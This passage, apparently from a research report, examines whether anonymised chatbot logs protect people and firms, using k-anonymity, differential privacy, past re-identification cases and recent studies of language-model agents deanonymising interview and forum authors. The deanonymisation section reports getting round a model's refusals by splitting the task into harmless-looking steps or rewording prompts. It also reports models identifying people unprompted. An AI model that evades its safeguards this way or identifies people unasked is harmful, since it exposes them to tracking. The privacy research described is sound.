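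A competitor who reads the rule in the chats has inferred something, but nothing specific to a person. In a similar example from the EDPB, a bank studies its old loans, finds that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and applies this finding to a new applicant. The old data can still be anonymous, because the bank has learned a general pattern and the applicant was never in the data.

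For doubtful cases, the EDPB suggests producing the anonymised data twice, once from the full records and once without John Smith's. If an inference about him works equally well both times, it does not come from his data. The provider would easily pass the same test for Ellen Marsh, because her 199 colleagues' chats would still reveal the rule without hers. Testing whether the company had lost something would require removing all 200 engineers' chats at once, which no privacy regulator asks for.

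### A crowd of 200 colleagues

Recital 26 does not put a number on acceptable risk, but the computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed one way of doing so in 1998. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same combination of quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other records. Someone who knows those details about a person can only narrow the search to at least k records, and so has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right one. To reach a given k, the data holder generalises values, so that an age of 34 becomes "30–39", or drops records that are too unusual.

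In this invented extract from the pump maker's chats, k is 4.

| Job | Region | Age | Illness mentioned | Bearing rule mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineer | North | 30–39 | Asthma | 30%, 8 °C, 200 days |
| Reliability engineer | North | 30–39 | Migraine | 30%, 8 °C, 200 days |
| Reliability engineer | North | 30–39 | Diabetes | 30%, 8 °C, 200 days |
| Reliability engineer | North | 30–39 | None | 30%, 8 °C, 200 days |

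A reader who knows that Ellen Marsh is a 34-year-old reliability engineer in the north cannot tell which illness is hers, but can tell which rule she uses, because all four rows contain the same one. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues described this flaw in 2006 as a lack of diversity, or homogeneity. If everyone in the group shares the sensitive value, being in the group does not conceal it. In an example from the EDPB's draft, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey question about the company's culture and that nobody gave more than 3 out of 5. The answers carry no names, but the manager now knows that every member of the team is critical.

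Suppose all 200 engineers have the same generalised job, region and age, and each has typed the rule at least once. Then k is 200, and a reader has a 0.5 per cent chance of guessing which engineer a record belongs to, but is certain to learn the rule from any record. Adding more such engineers would make each one harder to identify, but it would also give the reader more copies of the rule.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a remedy called l-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least l different, well-represented sensitive values. A provider could achieve this by mixing the pump maker's chats with those of nine other manufacturers, each with its own rule. A reader could no longer tell which manufacturer used which rule, but could still test all ten on old maintenance records to see which predicts failures best.

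### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of a computation rather than of a table. The result should be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. A computation M with some randomness in it is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would otherwise have been. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 times.

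Suppose a provider counts how many of the pump maker's engineers mention seal age when they discuss bearings, and the true count is 200. To protect each engineer at ε = 1, the provider adds random noise before publishing the count. With the standard choice, Laplace noise, the published figure is within 5 of the true count more than 99 per cent of the time. If Ellen Marsh had never used the chatbot, the true count would be 199, and nobody could reliably tell the difference from the published figure. But that figure is still clearly far from zero, so it shows that the whole company takes seal age into account.

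Differential privacy limits the extra risk people run by contributing their data, but it deliberately does not limit what others can learn about the group they belong to. An insurer can learn something about every smoker from a study that links smoking to cancer, including smokers who took no part, and hiding that link would defeat the purpose of the study. A method that a whole company uses is also a fact about a group, so differential privacy does not limit what others can learn about it.

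By definition, removing one engineer from the dataset can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε. These factors multiply, so removing 200 engineers can change it by a factor of up to e^(200ε). Protection of ε for each engineer therefore weakens to 200ε for the firm. The table gives the limit at ε = 1 for different numbers of engineers who have typed the rule.

| Engineers who typed the rule | How much more likely their data can make a result |
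|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 20 times |
| 10 | 22,000 times |
| 200 | about 7 × 10^86 times |

With 200 engineers, the guarantee gives no meaningful protection, because it would allow a result that is practically certain when the firm's data is included and practically impossible when it is not. The formula only sets an upper limit, so a given computation may leak far less and may not reveal the rule, but the pump maker could not rely on the guarantee to prevent it.

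The top row is more encouraging. If only one engineer has ever typed the rule, differential privacy protects it about as well as it protects her illness, because it limits the influence of everything she contributed. A mathematician who is the only person to have typed half of an unpublished proof gets the same protection. So differential privacy can protect a method by accident if few people have shared it with the chatbot.

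The strength of the guarantee depends on what the provider counts as one contribution. If the provider applies ε = 1 to each chat rather than each person, and an engineer repeats the rule in all 30 of her chats, her guarantee weakens to a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. A provider could instead treat a whole company as one contributor, a possible safeguard discussed in a later section.

### Statistics that do protect firms

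Statistics offices have long had to keep companies' data confidential as well as people's. Title 13, the law that governs the US Census Bureau, forbids publications that would identify the data of "any particular establishment or individual". A company that fills in a business survey worries mainly about its rivals, who know their own figures and can read the published totals.

Many offices handle this with the p-percent rule. The office subtracts the two largest contributions from a total and withholds the total if the remainder is less than p per cent of the largest contribution.

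Suppose three pump makers in a region have sales of 80, 15 and 5 million euros. If the office published the total of 100, the second-largest firm could subtract its own 15 and conclude that the largest had sold at most 85, about 6 per cent more than the true figure of 80. With p set at 10, the remainder, here the smallest firm's sales, would have to be at least 8. It is 5, so the office withholds the total. If the smallest firm had sold 10 instead, the office could have published the total of 105, because the second-largest firm's upper limit would then be 90, which is 12.5 per cent too high.

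Withholding one region's total is rarely enough, since a reader can find it by subtracting the other regions' totals from the national figure. The statistics office therefore has to withhold at least one more figure, so that subtraction gives only the sum of the withheld figures. In the EDPB's draft, the same subtraction reveals one person's pay. If a company's six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and the five in one team earn €480,000, the sixth earns €70,000.

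The p-percent rule protects a firm against its competitors, as the pump maker wants, but it works only for quantities. The office can calculate how closely a rival could estimate a firm's sales from a total that includes them. It can't do the same for a method, such as using seal age to predict bearing failure, because methods can't be added into a total and a rival's knowledge of one can't be measured as a percentage error.

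Asking firms for the numerical thresholds in the rule would reveal part of the method, even if their answers stayed confidential. An office could in principle ask every pump maker how old a seal has to be before it counts as a warning sign, and withhold any average that revealed one firm's answer of 200 days. But every competitor would already have learned from the question to look at the age of the seal.

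## The record of attacks on datasets released as anonymous

Since the late 1990s, researchers and journalists have repeatedly identified people in datasets that their holders called anonymous, or shown how someone could. OpenAI cited one of these cases when it tried to keep its 20 million chats out of court. Almost all of the cases are about identifying people. The exception, a 2018 map of jogging routes, is also the closest to the pump maker's problem.

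### How a linkage attack works

In a linkage attack, someone re-identifies a deidentified record by matching it with another source that carries names. The attacker:

1. finds details that both sources contain, such as birth date and postcode;
2. looks for a named person whose details match exactly one deidentified record;
3. rules out other people who might also fit, including people missing from the named source;
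4. reads the rest of the record, which now has a name.

Computer scientists use bits to measure how much a detail narrows the search for a person. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of eight billion people takes about 33 bits (log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 32.9). A detail that applies to a fraction p of people supplies log₂(1/p) bits. Sex supplies about 1 bit, and a birthday without the year about 8.5. If the details are independent, their bits add up.

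The table shows this calculation for William Weld, the Massachusetts governor targeted in the best-known attack. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) gives the population of Weld's ZIP code as about 35,000. The other rows assume equal numbers of men and women, evenly spread birthdays and 80 equally common ages.

| Detail | Bits | Running total | Expected number of people who fit |
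|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in ZIP code 02138 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 35,000 |
| Male | 1.0 | 18.8 | 17,500 |
| Born on 31 July | 8.5 | 27.3 | 48 |
| Born in 1945 | 6.3 | 33.6 | 0.6 |

The last figure is an average over all combinations of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. If one man is known to fit a combination, the chance that nobody else does is about 55 per cent, so these three ordinary details are just about enough to identify him.

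A reader who knows where a chat's writer works needs far fewer bits of information to identify her. Picking out one of the pump maker's 200 engineers takes 7.6 bits, which a job title and a home town might supply. A competitor who only wants the bearing rule doesn't need to identify the writer.

### The governor's hospital records

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held records on about 135,000 employees and relatives, with nearly a hundred details for each visit. Believing the records were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The data included the records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) reports paying twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived. The voter list and the insurance data both gave ZIP code, birth date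 and sex. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code. Using 1990 census figures, Sweeney estimated that these three details were likely to make 87 per cent of Americans unique.

Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, objects that the voter list could not support step 3. The list held 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000, and any of the unlisted residents might have shared Weld's details. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in the ZIP code. Among that many men, the chance that nobody else had Weld's birthday is about 62 per cent.

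According to Barth-Jones, the match was convincing because Weld was famous. He had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, what tests he had and that the diagnosis was flu. Someone with the insurance data could have found his record from the news alone. Most patients' hospital visits are not reported in the news, so the case is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could find their records.

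*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) redid the calculation with a statistical model. It put the chance that Weld was unique at 58 per cent, slightly below Barth-Jones's figure, but the chance that the match was right at 77 per cent. The second figure is higher because an attacker can also guess correctly when Weld is not unique. If one other man shares his details, a guess between the two is right half the time. Barth-Jones counts all of those cases as errors, so the two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than about how sure an attacker has to be. If the hospital records had also given the number of Weld's children (five), the match would have been 99.8 per cent certain.

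The Weld case helped shape HIPAA's safe harbor list, under which hospitals cut birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to three digits. Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would then have had the same details as 7,299 other people, so an attacker would have needed about 13 more bits of information to identify him.

### AOL's search logs

The closest forerunner of today's chat logs is a file of about 20 million searches that the internet company AOL published in August 2006. Some 650,000 people had made the searches over three months. AOL had replaced each username with a number, but it used the same number for all of a person's searches, so anyone could read them in sequence.

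In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, published in the New York Times, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced one of these sequences to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for "numb fingers", "60 single men", landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a particular subdivision and several people called Arnold. When the reporters read her some of the searches, she said, "Those are my searches," according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, but could not recall the existing copies.

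El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, consider the AOL release a poor test of deidentification because AOL had not altered the text of the searches. People often search for their own names and towns, and Arnold had done both. The objection is fair, and providers now filter the text. A filter like OpenAI's would probably have caught the surname, but it is harder to say whether it would have caught everything that pointed to Lilburn.

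In its December 2025 court filing, OpenAI nevertheless used the AOL case as evidence that deidentification alone cannot guarantee anonymity. Chats share the features of searches that the reporters relied on. People type both in their own words, with no reader in mind, and a long chat links a person's remarks much as AOL's user number linked a person's searches.

Chat logs reveal more about a proprietary method than search logs do. An engineer who searches for "seal age bearing failure" reveals only that she suspects a connection, but when she corrects a chatbot, she explains what the connection is.

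### Film ratings and card payments

Sweeney's attack used three details that anyone would recognise as risky. Two later studies suggested that almost anything in a detailed record of behaviour can serve as a quasi-identifier.

In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names. It told customers they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because the data was only a sample and Netflix had altered some of it.

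Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, assumed that an attacker knows a few films a subscriber has seen, with rough ratings and dates. Their program scores every record by how many of these films fit, giving more weight to rarely rated films. A film rated by 100 people counts two and a half times as much as one rated by 100,000. The program reports a match only if the highest score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. This requirement addresses Netflix's point about sampling. When the researchers deleted the right record and ran the program again, it usually reported no match.

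In a dataset of 480,189 subscribers' film ratings, eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68 per cent. Picking one record out of 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information. For the remaining 32 per cent, the two ratings left only about 3 of those bits unknown, equivalent to roughly eight equally likely candidates. The attack works because the data is sparse. Each subscriber has rated a tiny share of all films, and hardly any two have rated the same ones.

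Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the attack on a few dozen real users of IMDb, a site where people rate films publicly. They found convincing matches in the Netflix data for two of them. The best-matching record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next for one user and 15 for the other. From one subscriber's private ratings, they inferred his politics and guessed at his religious views. They could not confirm either match with Netflix, although gaps that large are very unlikely to arise by chance.

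De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data had no names or account numbers, but each customer had a random code that linked all their purchases. In their example, somebody knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer in the data did both, that person has found Scott and can see all his other purchases. Four such combinations of shop and day, picked at random, singled out 90 per cent of customers.

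The researchers blurred the data by grouping shops into clusters of 350, replacing days with 15-day windows and giving only approximate prices. Four purchases were then enough to single out fewer than 15 per cent of people, but ten were still enough for more than 80 per cent.

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, disputed this. They argued that the data had not been properly anonymized, and offered a k-anonymous synthetic dataset. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that the synthetic data did not resemble modern records, which hold many details per person and on which such methods fail. Narayanan and Shmatikov had made the same point about k-anonymity and film ratings. It applies even more to a 5,000-word chat, because a provider that made one vague enough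 to match several others would have little text left to train on.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, addressed a further objection, that people stand out only in small datasets. They estimated that four known points would single out 93 per cent of people in a location dataset of 60 million. They could prove a lower bound of only 22 per cent, but it rose to 87 per cent with a fifth point.

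### Unique is not the same as identified

The percentages in the Netflix and card studies are shares of records that stand out, not of people whom an attacker named. To name the person behind such a record, an attacker needs a second source that links the same details to a name, and there may not be one. Sweeney named one person out of about 135,000, the Times reporters one out of some 650,000, and Narayanan and Shmatikov two out of 480,189. De Montjoye and colleagues named nobody. These counts are low partly because one name was enough to prove the attackers' point.

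El Emam and colleagues screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified actual people, excluding studies that only estimated a risk. The average success rate was 26 per cent, with a wide confidence interval (5 to 48 per cent) because many of the datasets were small and the attacks differed greatly.

The sceptics mainly point out that only two of those 14 datasets met an existing standard for deidentification. The Massachusetts data had full birth dates and ZIP codes, and the Netflix data had exact dates, so neither would have passed HIPAA's safe harbor. One of the two that met a standard was a set of about 15,000 hospital records. A team of statisticians attacked it for the US health department, using an expensive commercial database. The hospital system checked their answers and found that they had correctly identified two patients, or 0.013 per cent.

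That is the best single piece of evidence that careful deidentification works, but it is one experiment. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to settle the matter either way. They also warned that failed attacks are less likely to reach publication, and that a criminal who succeeded would have no wish to publish. (The reviewers have an interest of their own. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, disclosed that all four of them do consulting on deidentification and that El Emam founded a company called Privacy Analytics.)

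Sceptics also argue that incomplete data gives people plausible deniability. Suppose an insurer publishes records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers, and an employer finds one that matches a member of staff. The insurer can answer that the record may belong to one of the 99,000 customers it left out. Rocher and colleagues built their model to test this defence. From a small sample, it estimates the probability p that a random person has a given combination of attributes. In a population of n, the chance that someone with that combination is unique is then

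(1 − p)^(n − 1).

If one person in a billion has a particular combination of attributes, someone who has it has about a 72 per cent chance of being unique among 330 million Americans. At one in 100 billion, the chance is 99.7 per cent, regardless of how many records the insurer held back. Each extra attribute makes the combination rarer. Rocher and colleagues estimate that an attacker with 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset.

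This estimate largely removes plausible deniability for detailed records, because an attacker can calculate how likely a match is to be correct. It does not answer the objection about the second source, because it assumes that the attacker already knows all 15 attributes of the person. Sceptics have a strong case when the data are short, coarse tables, but their critics have the stronger one for long records of behaviour.

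A chat is much more like a long record of behaviour, although there is little direct evidence about text. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of the use of doctors' notes in research, notes that none of the six attacks on health data in El Emam and colleagues' list involved clinical text. The review also found no published re-identification method that works when a secure system prevents researchers from bringing in a second dataset. Language models have since made it easier to work out who wrote something, as the next section describes.

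Both sides of the dispute count an attack as successful only if it reveals someone's name. If an attacker re-identified the pump maker's 6,000 chats at the rate the statisticians achieved with the hospital records, fewer than one chat would be re-identified on average. By the usual measure, the chats would count as very well protected even if the attacker had copied the rule.

### A map of jogging routes

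In 2017 Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of where its users exercise. Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap highlights locations of sensitive military bases through personnel's activities* reports that the map drew one billion activities as lines, with routes appearing brighter the more often people used them. Strava left out activities that users had marked as private and zones they had chosen to hide, according to MaltaToday's *Fitness app highlights sensitive military positions around the world*. The map showed no names or separate records, so there was nothing to link to other data.

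In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that Strava's public map of its users' activity showed American military bases. The routes of millions of users overlap in Europe and North America, but Fortune (2018) pointed out that almost the only people with expensive fitness trackers in a war zone are soldiers and aid workers, so a bright loop in an empty landscape is probably a base. FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a Guardian report that joggers had traced the internal layout of a large base that did not appear in Google's or Apple's satellite views. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal* adds that the map also revealed supply routes.

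Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) notes that the location of one headquarters on the map had long been an open secret, though its staff would not have wanted anyone to see their possible patrol routes. An organisation shows up only if enough of its members use the product. The article found very little activity at one of the largest Russian camps on the Ukrainian border, even though thousands of soldiers had been there.

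The armies lost information about where their bases were and how people moved around them, which are facts about the organisation rather than any particular soldier. Every soldier who went for a run made these facts clearer, whereas in most of the earlier cases more people in the data would have helped to hide the individual. A patrol route, unlike a base's layout, comes close to being a method, because it is a way of doing something that works better if the other side doesn't know it.

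The privacy settings did not help much either, because Strava had designed them for individuals. A soldier who marked her runs as private removed her own lines from the map, but the path still showed up from her colleagues' runs. Similarly, if an engineer at the pump maker opts out of having her chats used for training, her colleagues' chats can still reveal the company's methods.

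## Re-identifying people and companies from conversations

The reporters who traced Thelma Arnold through AOL's search logs had to read her searches and follow the clues themselves. A language model with web search can now do this kind of work in minutes from text alone, without matching columns of postcodes or film ratings. That makes it easier to find out who wrote a chat. For a company, it also matters whether identifying the writer exposes the writer's employer, and whether a competitor needs to know the employer at all.

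### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and picked out 24 that seemed to discuss published work. A model with web search found the right publication for six of them. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. The others were papers, which narrowed the possibilities to the listed authors.

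Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got around the model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. The interview format also helped, because the interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from start to finish, and its follow-up questions drew out details that made the project recognisable. A chatbot draws out similar details when it asks the pump engineer why her script needs the date of the last seal change.

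Li reported the results to Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, repeated the attack without splitting up the task. They used a program to try to identify 33 of the scientists and got names for 11. After checking by hand, they judged nine of the names correct. They could not be certain because the dataset does not identify the interviewees, so they needed people whose identities they already knew to get firmer figures.

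### Precision and recall when the target is a person

Researchers score these attacks by precision and recall, the measures used to test filters, but count people instead of identifiers. Suppose an attacker studies the chats of 100 engineers, names 50 of them and is right about 45. Precision is 45 out of 50 guesses, or 90 per cent, and recall is 45 out of 100 engineers, or 45 per cent. An attacker who names people only when nearly certain gets high precision and low recall.

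Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, personal websites and account names, but kept institutions, interests and the names of colleagues. An agent, a model that plans and runs its own searches, then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent. The process cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

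The agent did less well with people who had asked for career advice on a Reddit forum for software engineers, identifying nine of 36. With identifiers removed, many of their posts were generic talk about software, and much of what engineers type into a chatbot is probably similar.

### Finding one account among 89,000

An agent's success depends partly on the search engine it uses. To isolate what language models contribute, Lermen and colleagues also built an attack that needs no web access. The attacker has a profile of one person and must find the same person in a fixed pool of candidates.

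1. A model condenses each person's posts into a short profile.
2. A program turns every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 100 candidates closest to the target.
3. A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model also gives a confidence score. The attacker discards matches below a threshold, and can raise the threshold to get higher precision at the cost of recall.

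In the main test, the attacker had 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The older method in the table adapts the Netflix attack to compare lists of details such as skills, employers and cities.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

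The paper's main result is recall of up to 68 per cent at 90 per cent precision, compared with almost zero for the best older method. In the LinkedIn test, recall at that precision was 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates and still 55 per cent with 89,000. Extending the trend to a million candidates gives about 45 per cent, but nobody has tested this.

The researchers made further test pairs by splitting Reddit users' histories in two. When they split 9,781 film fans' comments by forum, recall at 90 per cent precision was only 8.5 per cent. Recall was 3 per cent for people who had mentioned a single film in both halves and 48 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more. Re-identification therefore depends heavily on how much text an attacker can attribute to one person. A provider that unlinks the pump engineer's 30 chats protects her far better than one that keeps them together under a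 code.

The way the researchers built these pairs probably inflates recall. People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn are not trying to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets better than recall does, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess less carefully about them.

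An attack's precision depends on how many of its targets are in the pool. Suppose an attack correctly identifies half of the targets who are in the pool and names the wrong person for 5 per cent of all targets, whether they are in the pool or not. If every target is in the pool, precision is 0.50 / 0.55, or 91 per cent. If only one target in 100 is in the pool, precision falls to 0.005 / 0.055, or 9 per cent.

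The attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack would still find 9 per cent of those people at 90 per cent precision. This figure is weakly supported because it depends on a rate of no more than about one false match per million people who are not in the pool, and the test included only 5,000 such people.

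### Writing style and short chats

Those attacks rely mainly on what people say about themselves. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used a model to match texts by writing style instead. For anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, they looked for others by the same reviewer. An embedding search narrowed tens of thousands of reviews to 2,000. The model then compared these in groups of ten, keeping the two best matches from each group, until about 20 remained. The program repeated this five times with different groupings and added up the scores.

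In 11 of 25 test cases, the final 20 included another review by the same person. Chance alone would produce such a match about once in 800 attempts. The 25 cases came from only nine volunteers. Reviewers often get several papers on the same subject, so the attack may have matched reviews by topic as well as style. It doesn't produce a name unless one of the linked texts is signed.

People are harder to identify from chats than from reviews because they type so little in chats. For *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations in which users typed a median of about 50 words per conversation. In their scenario, people use a chatbot under their own accounts and then switch to a service that hides the account but forwards the text. The provider compares the embeddings of the new, anonymous chats with those of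 the old ones.

This attack correctly matched at least one chat for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 programmers who used coding agents, but for at most about 10 per cent of users in a general collection of chats. In both tests, it wrongly matched 10 per cent of the people who had no history with the provider. The result for general chats is therefore weak, because if half of the anonymous users had a history, the attack would wrongly match at least as many people as it correctly matched.

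Programmers may be easier to recognise because they work on one project for months and keep mentioning the same parts of it, as the pump engineer also does. The attacker in this test is the provider, which is best placed to reidentify the data because it holds the old chats. OpenAI's promise not to reidentify deidentified data covers that attacker.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The agent correctly identified one person, a member of the researchers' own group, by combining an affiliation, a research topic and career dates scattered over several chats. From most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the user down to a broad group of people. The researchers had chosen the 30 conversations for their private content and left out sessions that were mostly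 about debugging code. The pump engineer's chat is roughly like the sessions they left out.

Models also guess wrong, more often for some people than others. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the messages contained personal information, yet the model misidentified half of the women as men and guessed the wrong country for about half of the Pakistani users, often the US or UK. An attacker who relied on such wrong guesses would search for the wrong person.

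The best estimate for ordinary professionals comes from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 Anthropic interviews rather than only the promising ones. They accepted a match only if repeated runs gave the same name, which left 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They then generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best models identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. Professors were much easier to find than actors, probably because a professor's research area and publications point to one person, while many actors share the credits of one film. Three models named 15 to 28 per cent of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

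The gap between 3 and 48 per cent is mostly due to the researchers' choice of people. Everyone in the second test had a presence on the web. A reliability engineer at a pump company may be harder to identify, because they may have little more than a LinkedIn page.

### Rewriting text to hide its author

Masking names does little against these attacks. Wen and Li ran Microsoft's Presidio on 143 of their artificial interviews, chosen from those that at least one model had solved. It changed 0.42 per cent of the characters, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85 per cent of the interviews. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a time span. Attackers can sometimes also restore the masked words. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes a model that recovered up to 80 per cent of masked passages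 using background documents.

A stronger defence has a language model rewrite the text. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a tool called AURA that works as follows:

1. A model with web search looks for details in the text that could lead to the speaker.
2. Another model repeatedly rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details, and the program marks every passage that changed.
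3. A model writes several replacements for the marked passages, and the program picks the version that reveals least, using loss of content to break ties.

The researchers tested the tool on 53 real Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had traced to a person or a small group. They measured usefulness by pairing facts about each interviewee with things that person had said, then counting how many of the 4,758 pairs a model could still recover. The re-identification ranges cover three attacking models.

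| Defence | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Earlier rewriting tool | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per word | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA removes about a quarter of the usefulness by this measure, and the rewriting method with the strictest mathematical guarantee removes all of it. AURA gives no guarantee, and a better attacker might recover more.

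The pump maker's main concern is the technical content that remains after deidentification. AURA lost mainly facts about the speaker and kept 96 to 98 per cent of the separate facts about what the interviewees had said. It is designed to preserve "domain knowledge", among other kinds of content. In the engineer's message, it might change "reliability engineer" to "someone who works with machines" but leave her explanation of the seal intact. That would be good for her and for a researcher studying how engineers use chatbots.

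Rewriting may help less with chat logs than with interviews. Pham and colleagues tried several rewriting methods, including one that removes emoji and catchphrases, but the attacks succeeded nearly as often as before. Their test counts a user as found if the attacker recognises any one of her chats, so a defence has to work on every chat.

Model makers can also try to make their products refuse to identify people. When Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it. Lermen adds in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the earlier experiments, that small changes to the prompt overcame some refusals, and that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. Models can also identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues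 gave Claude 4.5 two small tables and an ordinary question about the data, and in 70 to 80 per cent of cases it pointed out the one person who appeared in both.

### From the engineer to her employer

Anyone who identifies the engineer will usually learn where she works, because her LinkedIn page lists her employer. The company is easier to identify than she is, since any of its 200 engineers can reveal it.

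The bearing rule makes this worse. Suppose all 200 engineers have typed it. A reader who finds the same three thresholds (30 per cent, 8 °C and 200 days) in their chats can guess that the writers are colleagues, even if the provider has unlinked every chat. The reader then needs to identify only one engineer to identify the firm. If each engineer has the 3.4 per cent chance of being identified that Wen and Li found for interviewees, and the chances are independent, the probability of identifying at least one is 1 − 0.966^200, or 99.9 per cent. At a tenth of that rate, it is still about 50 per cent. Wrong matches matter less when identifying a firm than when identifying a person, because several guesses that lead to the same firm support one another.

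An unusual method can also identify its author. Li calls research projects "technically effective quasi-identifiers" because scientists describe them in specialised terms that few others use. In the interviews that Ko and colleagues traced, the agent inferred a narrow research field from a description of someone's workflow, found papers in that field, and ruled out authors whose role or dates did not fit.

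This works for scientists because they publish their methods. As long as the pump maker keeps the bearing rule secret, a web search cannot match it to anything, so secrecy protects the company's identity as well as the rule. But the details around the rule could still identify the company. If its brochure promises three weeks' warning of bearing failure, the engineer's last sentence could lead a reader to the company. A former employee or supplier who had seen the rule in use would recognise it.

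None of these experiments tried to identify companies, so there is no success rate to report, but companies turned up by accident. Wen and Li's first pass through the Anthropic interviews produced three confident answers that Wen and Li set aside because they were businesses instead of people. When Ko and colleagues had an agent work through 40 old AOL search histories, it traced ten people, some through business licences and company websites.

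### When it matters whose method it is

Some secrets are worth much more to people who know whom they are about. Suppose a chat reveals that an investment fund holds 40,000 tonnes of copper and has to sell by the end of the month. Traders who don't know which fund it is learn that somebody may be about to sell, but they can't tell whether the claim is true or still current. If they learn the fund's name, they can check the claim against what they know of the fund, watch for its orders and sell first.

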